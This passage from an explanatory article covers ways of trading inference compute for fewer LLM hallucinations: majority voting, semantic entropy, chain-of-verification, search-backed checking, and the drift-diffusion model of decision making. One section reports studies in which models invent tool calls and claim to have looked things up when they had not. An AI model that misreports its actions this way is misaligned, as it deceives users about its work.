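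Hallucination rates, by contrast, fell for all five models, including drops of 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The next table covers questions that a model got wrong with one sample but not with a vote of 15. It shows the percentage of these questions on which the vote produced an abstention rather than a correct answer.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
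|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9 | 85.5 |
| o3-mini | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6 | 98.6 |

"I don't know" can win a vote like any other answer. If a model abstains in 6 of 15 samples and spreads the other 9 over five different dates, the abstention wins, even though a single sample would more often have produced a date. This probably explains most of the fall, because abstentions all count as the same answer while wrong guesses are split among several.

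For GPT-5 mini, sampling several answers and taking a vote is a much better use of compute than longer thinking, which added wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 15 low-effort samples use about 4,400 reasoning tokens in total, compared with 3,300 for one high-effort answer, but they take roughly a tenth of the time when run in parallel. Voting is the better first choice for anyone who mainly wants fewer wrong answers.

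The gain may be smaller for stronger models, because their samples disagree less. In the original work, self-consistency raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K by 17.9 points, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that modern models solve most such problems in one attempt, so extra samples mainly add computation. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question on the US law school admission test. On one official test, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions, and their few errors appeared in all five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and spoiled none. These tests measure reasoning and don't let models abstain, so they provide little evidence about whether voting still reduces wrong answers on factual questions.

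### Semantic entropy

Disagreement among sampled answers is useful even when none of them should be chosen. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known measure of it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

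Simply comparing the text of the answers would exaggerate disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The method therefore groups answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* by adding up the probabilities of its answers and dividing by the total for all groups. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples, which works about as well and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.
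4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if ten answers all differ in meaning. In the invented example below, the right answer is 1874 and the product abstains when the entropy is above 0.5.

| Ten sampled answers | Most common answer | Semantic entropy | Product's response |
|---|---|---|---|
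| 1874 nine times, 1878 once | Right | 0.33 | Answers correctly |
| 1874 four times, 1878 three times, 1881 twice, 1890 once | Right | 1.28 | Abstains |
| 1878 six times, 1874 three times, 1881 once | Wrong | 0.90 | Abstains |
| 1878 ten times | Wrong | 0 | Answers wrongly |

The threshold loses a correct answer in the second row, prevents an error in the third, and has no effect in the fourth. Raising or lowering it changes how many correct answers the product loses for each error it avoids.

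Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its answer was true.

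Grouping the answers can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the answers in different groups and flagged them as a likely confabulation. Users have to decide how precise the answer to a question needs to be.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy would not catch errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors whose meaning stayed the same in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since an answer whose meaning never changes has an entropy of about 0 whether it is right or wrong.

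Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, using trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, comparing answers will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

High agreement can be a poor reason to trust an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 at a time. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less but were slightly more accurate. Agreement rose with correctness for every model and test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20–0.59. A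 smaller check on Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, gave broadly similar results.

Agreement between answers was somewhat more trustworthy when the model reasoned. When GPT-4.1 mini answered without being told to reason, 39% of its high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, compared with 28% when it reasoned step by step. Multiple-choice questions inflate agreement because a model may favor an option for its position in the list. Ding found that this bias explained part of the confidence on GPQA. Questions without listed options, such as one asking for a date, don't have this problem.

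Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated why wrong answers agree in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it preferred each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement among wrong answers for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The remainder may reflect differences between runs, since Ding's participants wrote their own prompts. Wrong answers therefore agree mainly because the model has a stable preference for a wrong answer on some questions. This also limits voting, since further sampling only confirms that answer.

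A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. The overlap was far larger in the Colombian law test, perhaps because a short list of options allows far fewer wrong answers than a free response. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of the answering model and of a second model that read its answer. Together, the probes detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same collection. The probes need labeled examples, and they also need access to the models' internal states, which customers of closed models usually lack.

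### Comparing long answers claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims and score each one. Two biographies of the same person can agree on every fact but present the facts in a different order, so comparing them whole or sentence by sentence would mostly measure differences in arrangement. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the claim. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions.

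The method was tested on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little online coverage. It identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The extra work adds up quickly, since a biography of seven claims needs 42 more answers at two questions per claim. The model can generate these answers in parallel, but only after it has finished the biography, split it into claims and written the questions, so the user waits for several steps in a row.

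A simpler method, SelfCheckGPT, samples the whole response several times and looks for sentences that the other versions contradict. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it along with probes meant to give a signal like semantic entropy with less computation.

False claims in a long answer tend to cluster. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that four Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim right after another one. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the first in a series, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Entropy probably drops because the model stays consistent with what it has already written, so an early unsupported claim makes later ones look certain. High entropy on one claim is therefore a reason to check the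 claims that come after it, even if their own entropy is low.

### Waiting for the slowest sample

On spare hardware, parallel samples take only as long as the slowest one, but that wait can still be noticeable. In Fronset's data, one call in ten took at least ten times as long as the median. If delays are independent, the chance of at least one such delay is 41% among five calls and 79% among 15. A product that waits for every sample would therefore often subject its users to a delay that only a tenth of them would see with a single call. It can avoid this by voting on the answers that arrive before a deadline, though this may favor the answers that took the least deliberation.

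Comparing the answers also takes time. Dates and names need only a quick text match, but semantic entropy needs a model to judge whether answers imply each other. If the method compares each new answer in both directions with one member of every existing group, ten answers with the same meaning require 18 judgments, and ten with different meanings require 90. These judgments are short and can run in parallel, so they add little delay, but they do increase the cost of each response.

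## Checking answers and looking up evidence

Comparing samples cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. Checking the answer might, depending on whether the check brings in new information. A model that checks from memory can use only what it has stored, although it may use that knowledge better when checking than when answering. A model that searches can also find facts it never learned.

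### Chain-of-verification

A well-known recipe for checking from memory is chain-of-verification, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It relies on the fact that a model often makes a mistake in a long answer that it would not make if asked about that point alone. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but a separate question about where Clinton was born produced the correct answer, Chicago. The method has four steps:

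1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

The third step leaves out the draft because a model that can see its earlier mistakes tends to repeat them. Open-ended questions such as "Where was Clinton born?" work better than yes-or-no questions such as "Was Clinton born in New York?", because models tend to agree with a claim whether or not it is true.

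The original tests used Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023. When asked to list people of a certain profession born in a certain city, it named an average of 0.59 correct people and 2.95 wrong ones without checking, and 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong with it. In biographies, checking raised the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported from 55.9% to 71.4%, but reduced the average number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Each biography therefore kept about nine supported facts and lost about half of its unsupported ones.

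On these tasks the method worked mainly by deleting claims, much as voting reduces errors mainly by making the model abstain. On closed-book questions with several short answers, it also helped the model give more of the correct answers. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%, and it gave 46% of all the correct answers, up from 38%.

Suppose a 300-token draft contains ten claims. The model writes a question about each claim, using 150 tokens in total. It then answers each question in 50 tokens, compares each answer with the draft in another 50, and writes a revised answer of 300 tokens. The total is 1,750 tokens, nearly six times the compute of the draft alone. The model can generate the ten answers in parallel, and then the ten comparisons, which leaves 850 tokens in sequence. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 8.5 seconds instead of 3.

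### Errors that a check from memory misses

If a model has learned something false, it will probably repeat it when it checks its own answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification can confirm wrong answers for this reason, especially in fields such as engineering that depend on detailed and changing information. The original results also point to this limit, since Llama 65B with chain-of-verification beat Perplexity's search-backed system on common facts in biographies but lost to it on very rare ones.

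A check can also reject a correct answer. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested how well several checkers, mostly running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the answers of research agents. The full system, DeepVerifier, breaks the problem into parts and verifies them. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, which fit a test of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

| Checker | Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 |
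|---|---|---|
| Model that judges without the verification step | 6 | 0 |
| Agent that judges without breaking the problem into parts | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |

The first checker accepted almost every answer, including all the right ones. DeepVerifier caught five times as many errors but also rejected about one in five right answers.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how accurate the model was before the check. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that it rejects. If the product abstains whenever the checker rejects an answer, and a wrong answer costs *c* points where a right one earns 1, the check is worthwhile if

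*c*(1 − *a*)*r* > *af*.

On the answers in the test, DeepVerifier is worthwhile if *c* is more than a third. If it had the same rates on a model that was right 80% of the time, it would reject about 14 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions, so *c* would have to be more than about 1.2. For a model that was right 95% of the time, the threshold would be more than 5. A checker that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one unless it also rejects a smaller share of right answers.

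A product that asks the model to try again after a rejection could do better or worse than this, because the new answer may be right or wrong.

### The same model with and without search

After their closed-book experiments, Zhao and colleagues directly tested what new information adds. They tested GPT-5 mini on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which ask for facts that are hard to find and depend on several conditions. In one version the model could search a fixed collection of documents, and in the other it had to rely on memory. They increased its inference compute in both.

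With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and the hallucination rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the top setting as at the bottom one, but its accuracy did not change and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points.

With search, errors fell because the model answered more accurately, not because it abstained more often. Based on the figures, it abstained on 42.2% of the questions with little compute and 39.0% with more. Among the questions it answered, the error rate fell from 29% to 13%. In the closed-book tests, by contrast, the models whose errors fell with longer thinking had mostly just abstained more. Search can improve accuracy because each new document can add information the model lacks, so the bound on closed-book answers no longer applies.

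The experiment covers one model, and people had selected and checked the documents, so the evidence was there to find. Extra searching may help less on the live web. On the same benchmark, *Rerank Before You Reason* found that using extra compute to rerank search results by relevance before the agent reads them often raised accuracy more than using it for additional reasoning.

### Checking each requirement of a question

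Search can also help choose among several answers. The same researchers, joined by Hui Chen, developed a method for this, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *FineVerify*. The model first splits the question into requirements that a correct answer must meet. An agent then searches for an answer, and the model looks for evidence on each requirement and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. The answer's score is

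*s* = number of supported requirements ÷ total number of requirements.

If every requirement has support, the process stops and returns that answer. Otherwise the agent searches again from the start, up to a set number of attempts, and the method returns the highest-scoring answer. The method scores every answer against the same list of requirements, so the scores are comparable.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over four tests of web research. Every method except the first used the same four attempts.

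| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| Majority vote | 60.1 | 73.1 |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8 | 75.5 |
| New answer written from all four | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| FineVerify | 67.4 | 76.9 |

With four attempts, FineVerify's lead over the next best method is too small to mean much, but the difference is clearer with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with FineVerify rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. With 12 attempts, it already scored higher than the larger GPT-5. Majority voting hardly improved with more attempts, because the right answer was often rare among plausible wrong ones.

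Most of the remaining errors came from the search. When at least one of GPT-5 mini's four answers on BrowseComp-Plus was right, FineVerify chose a right one 99.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.5%, so the agent must have found the right answer at least once on only about 61% of the questions, and better checking could have added almost nothing. On xbench-DeepSearch, another of the tests, FineVerify chose correctly 80.3% of the time, so better checking could have helped more.

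Wrong answers often meet most of the requirements. In a sample of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions, the model labeled 81% of the requirements supported. How the labels are scored therefore matters. Giving "not found" the same credit as "supported" lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above that of a single attempt. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the labels in samples from each model.

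The labels can also reveal errors in the questions. One question described an article's author as a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal, but FineVerify found no evidence that the author and the medalist were the same person. They turned out to be two people with the same name. The researchers found ten such errors among 200 questions, including some cases where a question had more than one valid answer.

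Stopping early saves compute, but each attempt has to wait for the previous check. Running all the attempts in parallel would usually be faster but use more compute. FineVerify also returns its best answer even if that answer has little support, so developers who want fewer hallucinations would need to add a minimum score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues mainly tested questions with one short answer, and a long report would need a different scoring method.

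Other research supports combining search with verification. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that using a verifier to choose the final answer made extra compute considerably more efficient. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) explains that simply giving an agent more steps often lets early tool errors and doubtful conclusions accumulate. Its agent sometimes discards its context and starts again, and it checks every answer it proposes.

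### Thinking before giving a verdict

Deliberating before judging an answer can make a checker less useful when false alarms must be rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, gave models a question, some retrieved documents and an answer, and asked whether the documents supported the answer. Deliberation made the verdicts more accurate overall. But when the researchers limited false alarms to at most 1% of the supported answers, models caught more hallucinations without deliberation.

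The first two columns below show results for a version of Llama-3-8B that was trained to detect hallucinations and deliberated first. The other two apply those rates to 100 answers, 20 of them hallucinated.

| False alarms | Hallucinations caught | False alarms among 80 sound answers | Caught among 20 hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (default) | 82.9% | 14 | 17 |
| 5% | 60.5% | 4 | 12 |
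| 3% | 53.0% | 2 | 11 |
| 1% | 35.4% | 1 | 7 |

On the related task of detecting unsafe text, with false alarms limited to 1%, a trained model caught 40.0% of the unsafe cases without deliberation and 13.8% with it.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes a model's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. No threshold can separate wrong verdicts from correct ones when their scores are equally extreme.

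A direct verdict is a single word, so it adds little generation time. If false alarms are a serious problem, the faster check may therefore be better. Averaging the scores from a direct verdict and a deliberated one kept the advantages of both, but the user has to wait for the deliberation. The score should come from the probability the model assigns to its verdict. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence instead, the models caught no hallucinations on several datasets at the 1% limit. The study used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger checkers may behave differently.

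### Missing and misleading sources

A search-backed answer depends on finding the right source and reading it correctly. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a test of models with web search, attributes 38.8% of errors to failed retrieval. Another 32.7% came from sources that were on the right topic but did not answer the specific question. Thinking longer about the retrieved pages cannot fix failed retrieval, but checking each requirement of the question separately might catch some of the sources that don't answer it.

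The models also had trouble with questions that contained a false premise. With six options, GPT-5 got 19% of these right, barely better than guessing, while Grok 4 got 70%.

A failed search can leave a model less accurate than no search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports an experiment by Fan and colleagues, who removed from a search index every document that supported the correct answer. MiniMax M2.5 had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 8.0% with the depleted index. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and every other model tested also did worse than it had without tools. Some of the lost answers may have become abstentions, which would be reasonable when a search finds nothing. The rest suggest that models replace correct answers from memory with something they have just read.

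As a precaution, the model can answer from memory while the search is running. This adds no waiting time if there is spare hardware, and if the answer from memory disagrees with the one based on the search, that is a reason to check more closely.

Poor choice of sources was already a problem in early products. FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, tested OpenAI's Deep Research after its launch in February 2025 and found that it often used company blogs or spam sites over authoritative sources. FutureSearch also warned that incomplete research is particularly dangerous when it looks thorough.

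### Invented tool calls

A model may claim to have looked something up when it has not. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 296 requests that they could fulfill only with a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village. The models had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, so the correct response was to say that they could not help. The table shows the percentage of the time that models invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

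| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| The same, trained to use tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, trained to think and then use tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4 | 56.8 |

Training on mathematics alone also raised the rate, so practice with tools does not fully explain the increase. The model trained to think first learned the tool tasks much better than the one trained to act directly, so the two differ in their skill at these tasks as well as in whether they think first. For Qwen3-8B, the difference without tools is only four requests and could be due to chance, but the difference with an irrelevant tool is far too large to be due to chance.

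Yin and colleagues found that prompt instructions reduced invented tool calls only a little. Further training to prevent them worked better but made the model worse at its tasks. The software that runs a product's tools keeps a record of every call, so a simpler defense is to check any search the model mentions against that record, which takes almost no time.

### How long web research takes

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) created *Deep Research Bench* to compare research agents on stored web pages, so that changes to the web would not affect the results. It now has 169 tasks, each with 10,000 to 100,000 pages. FutureSearch, which runs the benchmark, used it to test whether more reasoning effort helps. In a February 2026 article, quoted by Saxton (2026) in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, the company concluded that for three of four leading models, higher effort gave "equal or worse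 scores while costing significantly more". It attributed this to the difficulty of finding information, which extra deliberation does not reduce.

Later results are more favorable to high effort. These are the eight models that FutureSearch listed at both low and high effort in June 2026, with their scores out of 1 and costs per task.

| Model | Score, low → high | Cost, low → high |
|---|---|---|
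| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 → 0.540 | $0.23 → $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 → 0.549 | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.514 → 0.553 | $0.24 → $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 → 0.478 | $0.09 → $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.537 → 0.548 | $0.43 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 → 0.502 | $0.24 → $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 → 0.481 | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.498 → 0.479 | $0.10 → $0.14 |

Six of the eight models scored higher at high effort, four of them by more than 3 points out of 100. Gaps of a point or two are probably noise. Opus 4.8 scored lower at medium effort (0.474) than at either low or high. FutureSearch's earlier analysis, *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.531 at low effort instead of 0.514. The list predates GPT-6, so it does not show how the newest models respond to effort.

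The waits are much longer than for a closed-book answer. According to FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?*, Opus 4.6 took about 130 seconds per task at low effort and about six minutes at high effort. These times are partly due to providers' limits on how fast FutureSearch could use their models. The leaderboard lists only 73 and 183 seconds for the same settings, but these are estimates based on the number of steps the agent took, so they are a poor guide to how long a user would wait.

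For Opus 4.6, high effort raised the score by about 4 points, the cost by 29 cents and the wait by nearly four minutes. At the hourly wage that Sun and colleagues used, those minutes are worth about $2.14, about seven times the added cost.

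## How the drift-diffusion model explains speed and accuracy

A model that deliberates, votes or searches needs some way to determine when it has enough evidence to answer. Statisticians and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly for quick choices between two options. Their standard account, the drift-diffusion model, gives exact formulas for how accuracy and time depend on the quality of the evidence and on the amount required before answering.

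### The moving-dots task

In a common experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots move together, to the left or right, while the others jump about at random. The person presses a key to report the shared direction. In *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008), students' accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and their mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds when the share of dots moving together was raised from 5% to 50%.

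The random dots can make any single glimpse misleading, so it helps to add up the evidence over time. Let *x* be the running total, with positive values favoring the correct direction and negative values the wrong one. Over a short time d*t* it changes by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*,

where d*W* is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance d*t*. The person answers correctly if *x* reaches +*a* first and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first. The model has five main quantities:

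- The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct option. It is higher when more dots move together.
- The noise *s* is the size of the random fluctuations around that average.
- The boundary *a* is the amount of net evidence the person requires before answering.
- The starting point is the value of *x* before any evidence arrives. It is 0 for someone with no expectation either way. When 75% of the displays moved in one direction, Ratcliff and McKoon's students started closer to the boundary for that direction, so they reached it sooner and more often.
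- The non-decision time covers seeing the dots and pressing the key. It came to about 0.4 seconds in these experiments, more than half of a typical response time.

### What a higher boundary buys

With a starting point of 0, the model gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²)),

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²).

The table uses *v* = *s* = 1 and measures time in seconds. The last column is for someone who watches for a fixed time *T* and then picks whichever direction has more evidence. That person's accuracy is Φ(*v*√*T*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

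| Boundary | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Fixed time needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 4.40 |

Raising the boundary from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points to accuracy and about half a second to the average decision time. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 10 points and more than twice as much time. Better evidence improves both speed and accuracy. If the drift rate doubles and the boundary stays at 1, accuracy is again 98%, but the average decision takes only 0.48 seconds.

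Deciding when the evidence reaches a boundary is faster on average than deciding after a fixed time, because the person stops early when the first evidence points clearly one way and spends more time on trials where the evidence is mixed.

### Wald's sequential test

The idea of stopping at a boundary comes from statistics. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) described a way to choose between two hypotheses by checking the evidence after every observation instead of collecting a fixed number. George Barnard developed the same idea independently during the Second World War.

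Suppose each glimpse of the dots suggests the correct direction with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. A glimpse that suggests "right" then multiplies the odds of "right" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a glimpse against it divides them by 1.5. Only the lead matters, so 5 glimpses to 0 give the same odds as 20 to 15. Someone who stops as soon as either direction leads by five has odds of about 7.6 to 1 of being correct, or an accuracy of 88%. This takes 19 glimpses on average. A majority vote over a fixed number of glimpses would need about 35 to be as accurate.

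Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds rise or fall by a fixed step with each glimpse. As the glimpses become shorter and more frequent, this random walk becomes the drift-diffusion model. When the total is *x*, the log odds are 2*vx*/*s*², and the accuracy formula converts the log odds at the boundary into a probability.

In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. Wang (2026) showed that the continuous version with equal error rates needs between 36% and 75% less evidence on average than a fixed-sample test. The savings in the table above grow with the accuracy required, from 39% to 45% to 56%.

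The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the person knows how strong the evidence is and is unsure only which way it points. In the dots task, that means knowing how many dots move together. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that most realistic problems are more complicated because each hypothesis covers a range of possibilities. The result is also about average decision time, so a single decision can still take a long time.

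Psychologists adopted the test as a model of human choice in the 1960s. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) compares six models of two-way choice, including several based on networks of neurons. It shows that all but one reduce to the drift-diffusion model at suitable settings, which are also the settings where they perform best. The exception is the race model, which adds up the evidence for each option separately and ignores the difference between the totals.

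### The boundary that earns the most

Wald's test finds the fastest way to reach a given accuracy, but someone still has to choose the accuracy. One answer is to maximize the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. Let *D* be the time each question takes apart from the decision itself, including the wait for the next question. Then

reward rate = accuracy / (mean decision time + *D*).

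Bogacz and colleagues show that exactly one boundary maximizes it. In the notation used here, that boundary satisfies

exp(2*av*/*s*²) − 1 = 2(*v*²/*s*²)(*D* − *a*/*v*).

With *v* = *s* = 1 and *D* = 2 seconds, the best boundary is about 0.65.

| Boundary | Accuracy | Time per question | Correct answers per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 2.00 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.23 | 32.8 |
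| 0.65 | 79% | 2.37 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.93 | 25.0 |

Someone who is right 98% of the time gets no more correct answers in 100 seconds than someone who guesses. A longer gap between questions justifies more care, because chances to earn a reward come less often. With a gap *D* of 10 seconds, the best boundary is 1.45, which gives an accuracy of 95%.

Under this measure, a wrong answer carries no penalty beyond the missed reward. If each error also subtracts one point, the best boundary with a 2-second gap rises from 0.65 to 1.15, and accuracy rises from 79% to 91%. The best speed therefore depends on how much harm errors do and how good the evidence is.

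The best decision time is short for very easy questions, because they need little evidence, and for nearly impossible ones, because more evidence hardly helps. If errors carry no extra penalty, the best decision time peaks at about a fifth of *D*, when the error rate is about 18%.

People seem to find good boundaries slowly. Bogacz and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read medical test results one at a time until they chose a diagnosis. Their boundaries came close to the best value only after hundreds of trials. In other experiments, participants gave up some reward for greater accuracy, even when told to maximize reward. Setting the boundary too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount. In the example with a best boundary of 0.65, a boundary of 1 gives 31.9 correct answers per 100 seconds, while a boundary of 0.3 gives 30.9.

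### Why errors are often slow

In the simple model, correct and wrong answers take equally long on average. Ratcliff and McKoon note that this is almost never true in the data. Errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed.

In 1978, Roger Ratcliff explained the slow errors by letting the drift rate vary between trials, for example because attention varies. Suppose half the trials have a high drift rate, with 95% accuracy and an average time of 400 milliseconds, and the other half have a low one, with 80% accuracy and 600 milliseconds. Within each half, errors are as fast as correct answers. But four fifths of the errors come from the slow half, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers about 490.

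A varying starting point instead tends to produce fast errors. When a trial starts near the wrong boundary, the total is more likely to reach that boundary and has less distance to cover. This matters most when the boundaries are close together, so the model with both kinds of variation can produce fast errors under time pressure and slow errors otherwise.

Slow answers can be less accurate than fast ones even when extra time would improve every answer, because hard questions take longer. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) distinguish between a stopping time that an experimenter imposes and one that the person chooses. Later answers are more accurate if the experimenter stops the process at a random moment, but they can be equally accurate or less so if the person stops on reaching a boundary. To measure how waiting affects accuracy,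 a tester has to change the time allowed or the evidence required, not just sort a person's answers by speed.

### A limit on accuracy

Varying drift also limits how much waiting can achieve. If the drift rate has a normal distribution across trials, with mean *m* and standard deviation *q*, some trials have a negative drift rate, which means that the evidence points steadily towards the wrong answer. After a fixed time *T*, the total has mean *mT* and variance *s*²*T* + *q*²*T*², so

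accuracy = Φ(*m*√*T* / √(*s*² + *q*²*T*)).

As *T* grows, this approaches Φ(*m*/*q*), the share of trials with positive drift. Bogacz and colleagues show that raising the boundary leads to the same limit. Waiting averages out the noise within a trial, but it cannot correct a drift in the wrong direction. The table shows accuracy for choices forced at different times, with *s* = 1.

| Drift rate | 1 second | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | Limit |
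|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every trial | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Varies, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 76% | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| 0 on every trial | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 on every trial | 31% | 16% | 6% | 0% |

When the drift is zero, accuracy stays at chance however long the decision takes, so the best policy is to guess immediately. Waiting to reach a boundary takes a long time because the mean decision time is *a*²/*s*², which quadruples when the boundary *a* doubles.

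When the drift rate is negative, waiting for more evidence lowers accuracy. At a drift rate of −0.5, raising the boundary from 0.5 to 2 lowers accuracy from 38% to 12%. The person gets no warning of this, because the total is equally far from zero at the wrong and right boundaries. This may happen in memory tests that ask whether a word was on an earlier list, where the drift rate reflects how well the word matches what the person remembers. A new word that closely resembles a listed one could produce steady evidence for the wrong answer.

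The second row of the table mixes such cases. With more time, answers improve on trials with positive drift and get worse on those with negative drift. The average still rises, but more and more slowly, and it doesn't show that an immediate guess would have been better on some trials.

Varying drift is one possible reason why people fall short of perfect accuracy even with unlimited time. Bogacz and colleagues mention another explanation, by Ratcliff, in which the total cannot grow beyond a certain size.

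### People under time pressure

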